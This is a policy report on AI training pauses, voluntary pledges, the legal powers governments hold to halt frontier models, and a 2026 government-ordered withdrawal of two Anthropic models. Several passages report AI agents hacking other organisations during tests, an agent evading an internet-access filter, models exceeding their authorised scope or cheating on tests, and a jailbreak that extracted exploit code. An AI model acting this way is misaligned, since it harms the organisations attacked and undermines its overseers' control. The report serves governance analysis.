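On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, 2026). An external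 auditor could make it more likely that someone notices a dangerous practice, but a company that ignored the auditor would break no law. It would, however, be defying a president whose government had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June.

### The pauses that companies chose

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. KTVU lists the cases. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training afterwards.

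OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, which it traced to its own agents on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

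The second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

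OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). KTVU adds that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns.

Any customer could confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra was not on sale, but for the training pauses, the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of what had stopped and when. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the Hugging Face attack in August, but neither investigated OpenAI's training schedule.

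Anthropic announced its own summer pause on 31 August. It had stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic's post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), describes a narrower pause, in which the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before going back, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Moving that many people is expensive, and staff would probably have noticed if it had not happened, so a false account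 might have leaked. But outsiders could not tell which training had stopped.

The delay Amodei announced on 30 November had no such trigger. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, and he said it would wait longer if safety work had not progressed enough by then. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he attributed the decision to a higher standard of safety rather than a specific incident. He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

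Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training begins. The company also decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. Alongside the delay, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the post complains that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety research.

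The same post offers some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights better against theft. Investors can't verify the dates either, but they could sue under securities law if the statement turned out to be false, which gave Anthropic a reason to be truthful that it would not have had in a blog post.

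Better checks seem feasible. METR's researchers had spent about eleven weeks between August and October reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff about how fast its models were improving. An evaluator with similar access could check the queue of training jobs and report whether the large run had started. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, which would make this easier.

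### Did the appeals cause the pauses?

The timing suggests that incidents, rather than outside calls, led developers to pause. In 2023 a widely publicised letter asked for a specific halt, and six months later no leading developer had agreed to one. In 2026 OpenAI announced a pause four weeks after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its agents, and a broader one within days of the September incident. Both companies gave their own models' conduct as the reason. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in between, but it did not ask them to stop anything.

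Incidents alone don't fully explain the pauses. Meta disclosed a break-in by its Muse model on 5 August, yet when Anthropic revealed its training pause about four weeks later, Nolan counted Anthropic as only the second leading lab to have done so. Companies may react differently to similar accidents because their staff, customers or managers take the danger more or less seriously, and years of public argument could have influenced those attitudes. Companies may also have paused partly because of the threat of another halt order like the one Anthropic received in June.

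The November delay is the best candidate for a response to outside pressure, because no accident set it off. But the most recent prominent call for a slowdown was Amodei's own, and the prospectus shows that Anthropic had decided on a delay by late October. The reason it gave in the prospectus was the theft of weights, which threatens its business as well as the public. Nothing in this record shows that a request from people without legal power made a company stop work it wanted to continue.

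The voluntary pauses were also much smaller than the appeals had requested. The 2023 letter called for a verifiable pause of at least six months by every key developer. Anthropic's delay covered one company and one stage of training, and its minimum length was less than a quarter as long. The company kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November.

### Promises that depend on rivals

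Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards that the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

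A promise of this kind limits how long any pause can last. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and its rivals keep working at the same pace. After a three-month pause the lead is gone, and the company may resume whether or not its safeguards are ready. If the companies start level, nobody has to pause. Since Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, the company will often not have to stop at all, or will be free to restart soon.

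Other conditional promises depend on what every rival does. Tech Trenches describes a June 2026 pledge in which Anthropic would slow down only if all its competitors did, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept". If four developers each promise to stop once the other three have stopped, all four can carry on indefinitely without breaking their word. Treaties often avoid this problem with a clause that brings the obligations into force for everyone on the same day, once enough parties have signed. The developers would need something similar, and a way to see that the others had stopped.

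Anthropic began the November delay without waiting for its rivals, and relied on its own judgement of when to resume. Amodei's most general promise also depends on the company's judgement. He believes that AI can be built safely, and says that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain how the company would find out that it was wrong. An outsider who wanted to hold Anthropic to the promise would have to show what its leaders believed.

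### The case against stopping alone

Developers' main reason for refusing is that a company that stops alone loses ground without making the world much safer, because its rivals finish the same work a little later. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, answers that the companies helped create this situation. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* repeats his remark to Axios that "the race dynamic might not have escalated" if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. A law would bind all domestic rivals at once, which would remove most of the disadvantage of stopping first. Amodei now supports legislation too, and writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

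Domestic law can't remove the objection that China might continue. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He puts the American lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is more secure and that the United States has other ways to slow China down. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Amodei's answer would show whether China is the real obstacle, because his other reasons, the benefits of AI and his confidence in building it safely, would also count against a global pause.

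In an interview with Albergotti (2023) for *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, Tegmark called the problem "overhyped". He said the Chinese government had cracked down on its technology companies harder than the American one had, and feared losing control to a company that built superintelligence. That may be a good reason to expect China to restrain its own developers, but it doesn't assure an American company that China would do so while that company was paused.

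Antitrust law is another obstacle to a private bargain. In the United States, competitors that agree among themselves to limit output or delay products can be prosecuted under the Sherman Act. This is a reason to involve the government, and companies are generally free to lobby together for a rule, as they did with "Pacing the Frontier". But the Act does not stop a company from deciding alone to delay its own model, as Anthropic did in November.

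The cost of a short delay is uncertain. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced his delay, so investors do not seem to have been alarmed. However, Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. Investors had also known since October about a delay of more than a month.

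### What an ignored appeal can still achieve

Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause in 2023, but wanted people to feel safe discussing one without being branded "Luddite scaremongers". By that standard the letter did fairly well. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) cites congressional hearings, emergency White House meetings and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, was less impressed, noting that no new laws had passed. The letter's influence is also hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which was spreading faster than any earlier app and would have attracted politicians' attention anyway.

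The effect on staff is easier to see. In 2023 only a handful of the prominent signatories worked for leading developers, but in 2026 more than a thousand employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", as did several of their bosses. Yet 267 of the 1,134 people on the first day's list, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Employees who hesitate to publicly sign a letter that their employer endorses would probably hesitate much more to report that employer for secretly breaking a halt.

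Accidents seem to be at least as useful to legislators as letters. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI cited agents that had cheated on tests and hacked real companies, and called this "a warning shot" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). An earlier appeal may still help after an accident, because it contains proposals that legislators can use. The 2023 letter, for example, had asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters and liability for harm.

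Repeated appeals can also lose force. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the developer Inflection AI, told Axios in 2023 that the letter's organisers had damaged their standing with the developers whose cooperation they needed. By September of that year Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, was no longer hoping for a six-month pause, only that a British summit would help with "slowing down" AI. The signatories had made no threats, so they did not lose a reputation for carrying them out, but each appeal that passes without consequence gives developers more evidence that the next one will too.

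Readers who suspect a sales pitch will discount a company's own warning about AI, even when it is sincere. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's June report came days after the company had reportedly filed to go public. Tech Trenches finds the same pattern through the rest of the year, but concedes that it can't prove anyone planned the timing.

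Signatories could give an appeal more force by attaching a consequence to refusal. Developers depend on a fairly small number of skilled researchers, and 533 of Anthropic's employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day. If that many people publicly promised to stop work on a training run unless outside evaluators could inspect it, the company would risk a real loss even without legal force. The promise would face the same credibility problem as any other issuer's, because each employee would have to give up a salary and shares to carry it out, and management would expect most of them not to.

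## Who can legally order a halt, and with what penalties?

Several governments can order a developer to take a model off the market, but few can clearly order it to stop training one. Most existing rules were designed for products, so a developer's duties begin when it offers a model to somebody else. The laws that do cover training mostly address problems such as the misuse of personal data, rather than dangerous capabilities.

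### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). An operator has to stop a banned practice without waiting for an order. If it does not, Article 99 lets national authorities fine it up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But none of the bans depends on how capable a model is, so a developer can obey them all and keep training larger models.

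The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission supervises them through its AI Office, which normally starts by requesting information under Article 91. If the answers are inadequate, or the office suspects a risk of large-scale harm, it can demand access to the model and evaluate it under Article 92. Outside experts can carry out the evaluation on its behalf.

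The official text in the European Commission's *Article 93* gives the Commission the power to halt a model. It may "request" that a provider meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments then, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

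The Commission could probably move faster than this sequence suggests. The dialogue is optional, and while Article 93 ties risk-reduction measures to the findings of an evaluation, a withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Providers still have a right to be heard. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives them the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety checks. That law normally allows them at least ten working days to reply, but authorities can skip the wait in urgent cases.

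The penalty is the weaker part. In the earlier worked example, a 3% fine equaled only about two months of the model's revenue. Article 93 also covers only requests to providers and does not mention the cloud companies or app stores that could cut off a provider that refuses to comply.

### What the Commission has used so far

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set asked unnamed companies, including developers of some of the most advanced models, about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first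 requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found the requests less simple than their title of "Simple request for information" suggests.

In September a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on what developers told it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on their safety incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU. It also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow the questions with "the full escalation ladder", up to market removal and fines. So by late November the Commission had publicly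 used only the lowest step on that ladder, requesting information.

Fines may take much longer. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), draft procedural rules published in October would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and any of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A long deadline stops a company from escaping punishment by dragging out an investigation, but the fine can still come too late to deter.

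### Does the Act reach training or internal use?

The EU AI Act mostly does not cover models that have not been made available on the EU market. According to European Commission guidance, its rules on general-purpose models apply to providers that place a model on that market, wherever they are based. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. A recital also excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if these are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model also presupposes that someone outside the company has it.

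The Act gives the Commission some warning. A developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for systemic risk, which the Act presumes at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But knowing about a training run does not by itself enable the Commission to stop it. A developer that kept its best model in-house, as OpenAI did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, could argue that Article 93 did not apply to that model, and no court has yet ruled on the point.

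Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), European national authorities can ban a company from processing personal data, temporarily or permanently, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of turnover. Training on scraped web pages almost always involves personal data, so such a ban can stop it. However, the authority has to show that the company broke data protection law, and a company that fixed the breach could resume training an equally dangerous model.

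### What the US federal government can stop

No federal statute gives an American agency a general power to halt a dangerous model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Officials who want to stop a model have to use powers that Congress granted for other purposes.

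Export controls are the fastest of these. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals inside the United States. It can impose the requirement on a single company by private letter. Americans can lose access to a service too if the company cannot tell which users are foreign, as happened with Anthropic in June 2026. A wilful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The department can also bar a company from exporting at all, which would probably frighten a developer with customers worldwide more than the fine would.

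Export controls affect training only indirectly. A licence requirement could prevent the many foreign researchers at frontier developers from working on a model, but American citizens could continue the same training run on American chips.

Courts have fewer limits on what they can stop. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days or even hours, and can punish disobedience with daily fines or jail. The order can cover any activity, including training, but somebody must first bring a case under an existing law. To get a preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial, the plaintiff must show that they will probably win, that they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the order is fair and in the public interest. A plaintiff who fears a catastrophe that has never happened will find the first two especially hard to show. Plaintiffs have sued Anthropic, Google,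 Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop AI development, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

Copyright law gives judges a narrower power to order the destruction of infringing copies. *The New York Times* asked for this remedy against OpenAI's models when it sued the company in 2023.

### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made several companies destroy models. The first such order, in 2019, required Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 a settlement required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models trained on its users' photos. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed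 their accounts.

The reasoning is that a company should not keep the benefit of data it obtained unlawfully. Since nobody can reliably extract one person's photos from a trained model, the company has to delete the whole model and train another without them. In 2023 the FTC went beyond deletion in its settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It barred Rite Aid from using such systems for security for five years.

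A company that violates a final FTC order faces a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation, and each day can count as a separate violation. These fines add up quickly for a small firm, but for the developer in the earlier example, whose model earned $1 billion a month, $50,000 a day would be about 0.15% of the model's daily revenue. The FTC could also argue that every affected customer was a separate violation, and a court could issue an injunction.

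No deletion order has ever removed a frontier model. Investigations usually take months or years, and the FTC has to find that the company deceived or unfairly harmed people. It would have little basis for ordering a company to delete a model trained on lawful data simply because the model was too capable. The FTC can also reverse its orders. In 2024 it barred Rytr from selling a tool that wrote customer reviews, and a year later, under new leadership, it set the order aside, citing the Trump administration's AI policy.

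### State laws require disclosure

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer also breaks the law if it violates its published framework, so a company that promised in its framework to pause in certain circumstances could be liable for carrying on. But the model in the example earns $1 million in about 43 minutes, and developers write the frameworks themselves. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and worries that companies will submit one document for the law and keep a different one "for real".

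New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed forbade developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers dropped that ban from the final text they negotiated with the governor. Illinois has adopted a similar law that adds independent audits.

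None of the three lets an official order a developer to stop. If a legislature later created that power, their incident reports, audits and whistleblower protections could make a halt order more credible by helping the state detect breaches. California's November proposal for emergency halts would build on SB 53 in this way.

### Britain and China

Britain has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only by agreement with developers, and it cannot block a release. The data protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, can ask a court to make internet providers block a service that persistently breaks that law. Either power could cut off British users' access to a chatbot, but only for a breach of data protection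 or online safety rules, and neither was designed to stop the training of a dangerous model.

China controls public release more tightly. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The rules don't cover systems that a company uses only for research or internally, so on paper they leave the same gap as the EU's. But the Chinese government also has many informal ways to press a company, and a Chinese developer would probably take an unofficial request to stop training very seriously.

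### When a certificate matters

Standards bodies cannot order anyone to stop. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, publishes a standard for managing AI risks, ISO/IEC 42001, but leaves certification to independent auditors. An auditor who finds serious failings can suspend or withdraw a company's certificate. The company can then carry on as before, unless someone else requires the certificate.

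Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will need a CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU rules. If the marking or the paperwork behind it is missing and the provider does not correct this in time, national authorities must restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 83*. A company that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply, which gives the bodies that write them considerable influence. But the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Most providers will also be able to assess their own systems, and general-purpose models need no certificate.

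Buyers and insurers could make certification matter sooner. If a government bought AI only from certified developers, a developer that lost its certificate would lose its government sales. This would affect a company that sells mainly to hospitals and ministries far more than one that earns its money from consumers. It would hardly affect an internal training run, which has no buyer yet, unless both the certificate and the contracts covered the developer's conduct during training.

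### Amodei's five principles

Developers have proposed new powers to halt AI but disagree about who should hold them. OpenAI and Anthropic published plans eight days apart in June 2026. OpenAI's plan would not let an outside evaluator block a release, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compared this power to the rules for cars, aircraft and drugs. Anthropic's plan would also fine companies in proportion to their global revenue, with larger fines for repeated violations, according to Quartz.

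The legislative principles that Amodei published on 30 November extend the power to block from release to training. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the fullest account of them:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of every frontier model before training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
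3. Outside evaluators would have employee-like access to developers, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.
4. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.
5. An agency could stop a developer from training or deploying a model whose capabilities had passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Regulators could extend the waiting period, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, as quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. He previously considered limiting how much compute companies could use for capabilities research, but now prefers thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer.

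Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to "a license to train", because an agency could stop a run even without an imminent danger. That would fill the largest gap in existing law. The embedded evaluators would also help with detection. It is less clear what the penalty would be or how quickly the agency could act. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials cannot act arbitrarily or in secret. This would make operators' obligations clearer, but if the process took months, the training run would often finish first.

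OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay the same day. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but according to Parekh, they named no government role or means of enforcement.

Congress was already considering narrower powers. Before the November elections, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. In the House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that would let the Homeland Security secretary order companies to throttle, suspend or shut down AI products. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), which opposes such laws, describes both bills. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but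 President Trump can veto what they pass.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency has written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deployment. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

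The penalties in Sen. Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI are far heavier than any in current AI law. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Executives cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders the way a company can treat a fine as a business expense. Dissolution is a less credible threat than prison because it would also hurt the government.

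The definition of superintelligence is a bigger difficulty. The sponsors' summary defines it as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say current models already qualify. A press release reposted by the Orlando Advocate gives a stricter definition, requiring a system to exceed human performance across most domains. A developer facing prison would need to know which test applied, and prosecutors would struggle to convict anyone if experts disagreed.

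The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress when its sponsors introduced it in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Several current employees of AI companies endorsed it.

### Would licensing protect the leading companies?

Since October 2025, David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. In August 2026 he compared federal testing to the American offices where drivers queue for licences, calling it "a DMV for AI", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He predicted that models would wait for approval while China moved ahead. In September he told Amodei and Altman that their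 companies were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026).

Townhall's opinion piece *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes the economic argument that an audit costs roughly the same whatever a company's size, so a large developer can easily afford one and a start-up may not be able to. It also claims that METR, the likely evaluator, has ties to Anthropic's investors, and criticizes Amodei's September essay for leaving out product liability, which would cost Anthropic money.

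Anthropic's June framework addresses the point about start-ups because it covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. A company that spends that much on research can afford an audit. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei's November principles address the complaint about liability, because companies would remain liable for harm even if they complied with the new rules.

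Neither answer settles who will do the testing. Amodei would let government agencies do it, which would avoid relying on METR. But the agencies would still need experts, many of whom have worked for the developers or for groups with the same donors. The thresholds would also cover Meta, whose open models compete with Anthropic's. Sacks would instead have the leading companies simply slow down, which would avoid capture but leave outsiders with nothing to enforce.

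### Is the plan too weak?

Other critics think Amodei's proposals would restrain developers too little. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, called the waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams. If training took no time, a wait of 60 to 90 days would still allow four to six generations of models a year, each helping to build the next. Regulators could extend the wait, but they would have to decide to do so each time, under pressure from the company.

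Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, so case-by-case approval could give companies a "stamp of approval" for carrying on. This objection to thresholds is serious, but it also applies to a ban on superintelligence, because officials would need similar tests to decide which models the ban covered. A halt on all training above a fixed amount of compute would be easier to apply, though it would also stop some harmless models.

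Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October 2026 that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has promised to make enacting his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

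The table compares the existing powers with the two main proposals.

| Power | Activity it reaches | Speed | Maximum penalty | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Sale or use of specific kinds of AI | Ban applies automatically; fines need an investigation | €35 million or 7% of turnover | No known fine on a frontier developer |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Availability of general-purpose models in the EU | About two weeks at the fastest, less if urgent | €15 million or 3% of turnover | No; information requests only |
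| EU data protection ban | Training or services that use personal data | Days if urgent | €20 million or 4% of turnover | Yes, including against ChatGPT in Italy |
| US export controls | Foreign access to models, technology and chips | Hours | 20 years in prison; loss of export rights | Yes, June 2026 |
| US court injunction | Any activity that probably breaks a law | Hours to months | Escalating fines, jail | No known halt of frontier training |
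| FTC deletion order | Models built on unlawfully obtained data | Months to years | Over $50,000 per violation, possibly per day | Yes, since 2019, on smaller models |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | None; they require disclosure or audits | No power to halt | $1 million per violation in California; $3 million for repeat violations in New York | No power to halt |
| UK data protection notice | Processing of personal data | Weeks to months | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | Yes, against Clearview |
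| Chinese rules on generative AI | Services offered to the public | At the regulator's discretion | Suspension, plus fines under other laws | Yes, against small services |
| Amodei's principles (proposed) | Training, internal use and release | Depends on the administrative process | Not specified; the June plan had revenue-based fines | Not law |
| Sanders–Casar bill (proposed) | Development and deployment | Pause would start immediately | Dissolution; 20 years in prison | Not law |

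## What happened when governments ordered models withdrawn and the companies obeyed?

In three well-documented cases since 2023, an operator switched off an AI service within about a day of receiving a formal order. In the largest, an American order in June 2026 led a company to withdraw two frontier models from customers worldwide. This case is also the most informative, because officials had tried to persuade the company earlier that day.

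### From launch to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5's filters included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling a cyberattack. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, a source close to the company told Axios. Agencies within the Commerce Department had also tested Fable 5 and cleared it, according to people close to the matter cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

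Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, told the company first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also took the matter to senior officials on 11 June, as Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. At least five other companies called officials too.

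Accounts of the next day differ. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, says that the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow. According to an Anthropic source, officials phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

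In Axios' timeline, the 90-minute deadline came with the phone call, though some reports treat it as the deadline for obeying the order. It ran out at 2:30 p.m. with both models still online. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic let an oral deadline pass, then obeyed a written order in under five hours, though its view of the danger had not changed. The threat of an order had not been enough to make it comply. Amodei kept arguing after officials told the company that export controls were coming. He may have doubted that they would impose them. The Irish Times noted that President Trump's executive order on frontier models, then ten days old, did not give the government power to block a release.

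### An order about foreigners that cut off everyone

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models or giving foreign nationals access to them, even inside the United States. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June reported that breaches would bring financial and civil penalties. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, since a user's internet address suggests their location but not their citizenship. Serving any customer therefore risked an unlicensed export, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

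The order's terms didn't bar American citizens from using the models, but it led to the complete withdrawal that officials had demanded at 1 p.m. They probably intended this, since one of them told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. The order didn't cover Anthropic's other models or its training runs, and it didn't bar American employees from using the two models internally.

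The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because enforcement depends on tracking physical goods. The June order shows that a hosted model can have a chokepoint too. Customers reached Fable 5 through servers and never held its weights, so one company could cut them all off. The institute's argument is much stronger for models with open weights.

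### What Anthropic changed to get the models back

Officials gave different accounts of what would end the halt. One said the government's defences had to be ready, which might take a few weeks. Another told the *Financial Times* that fixing the jailbreak could be enough. Anthropic flew senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to find out more.

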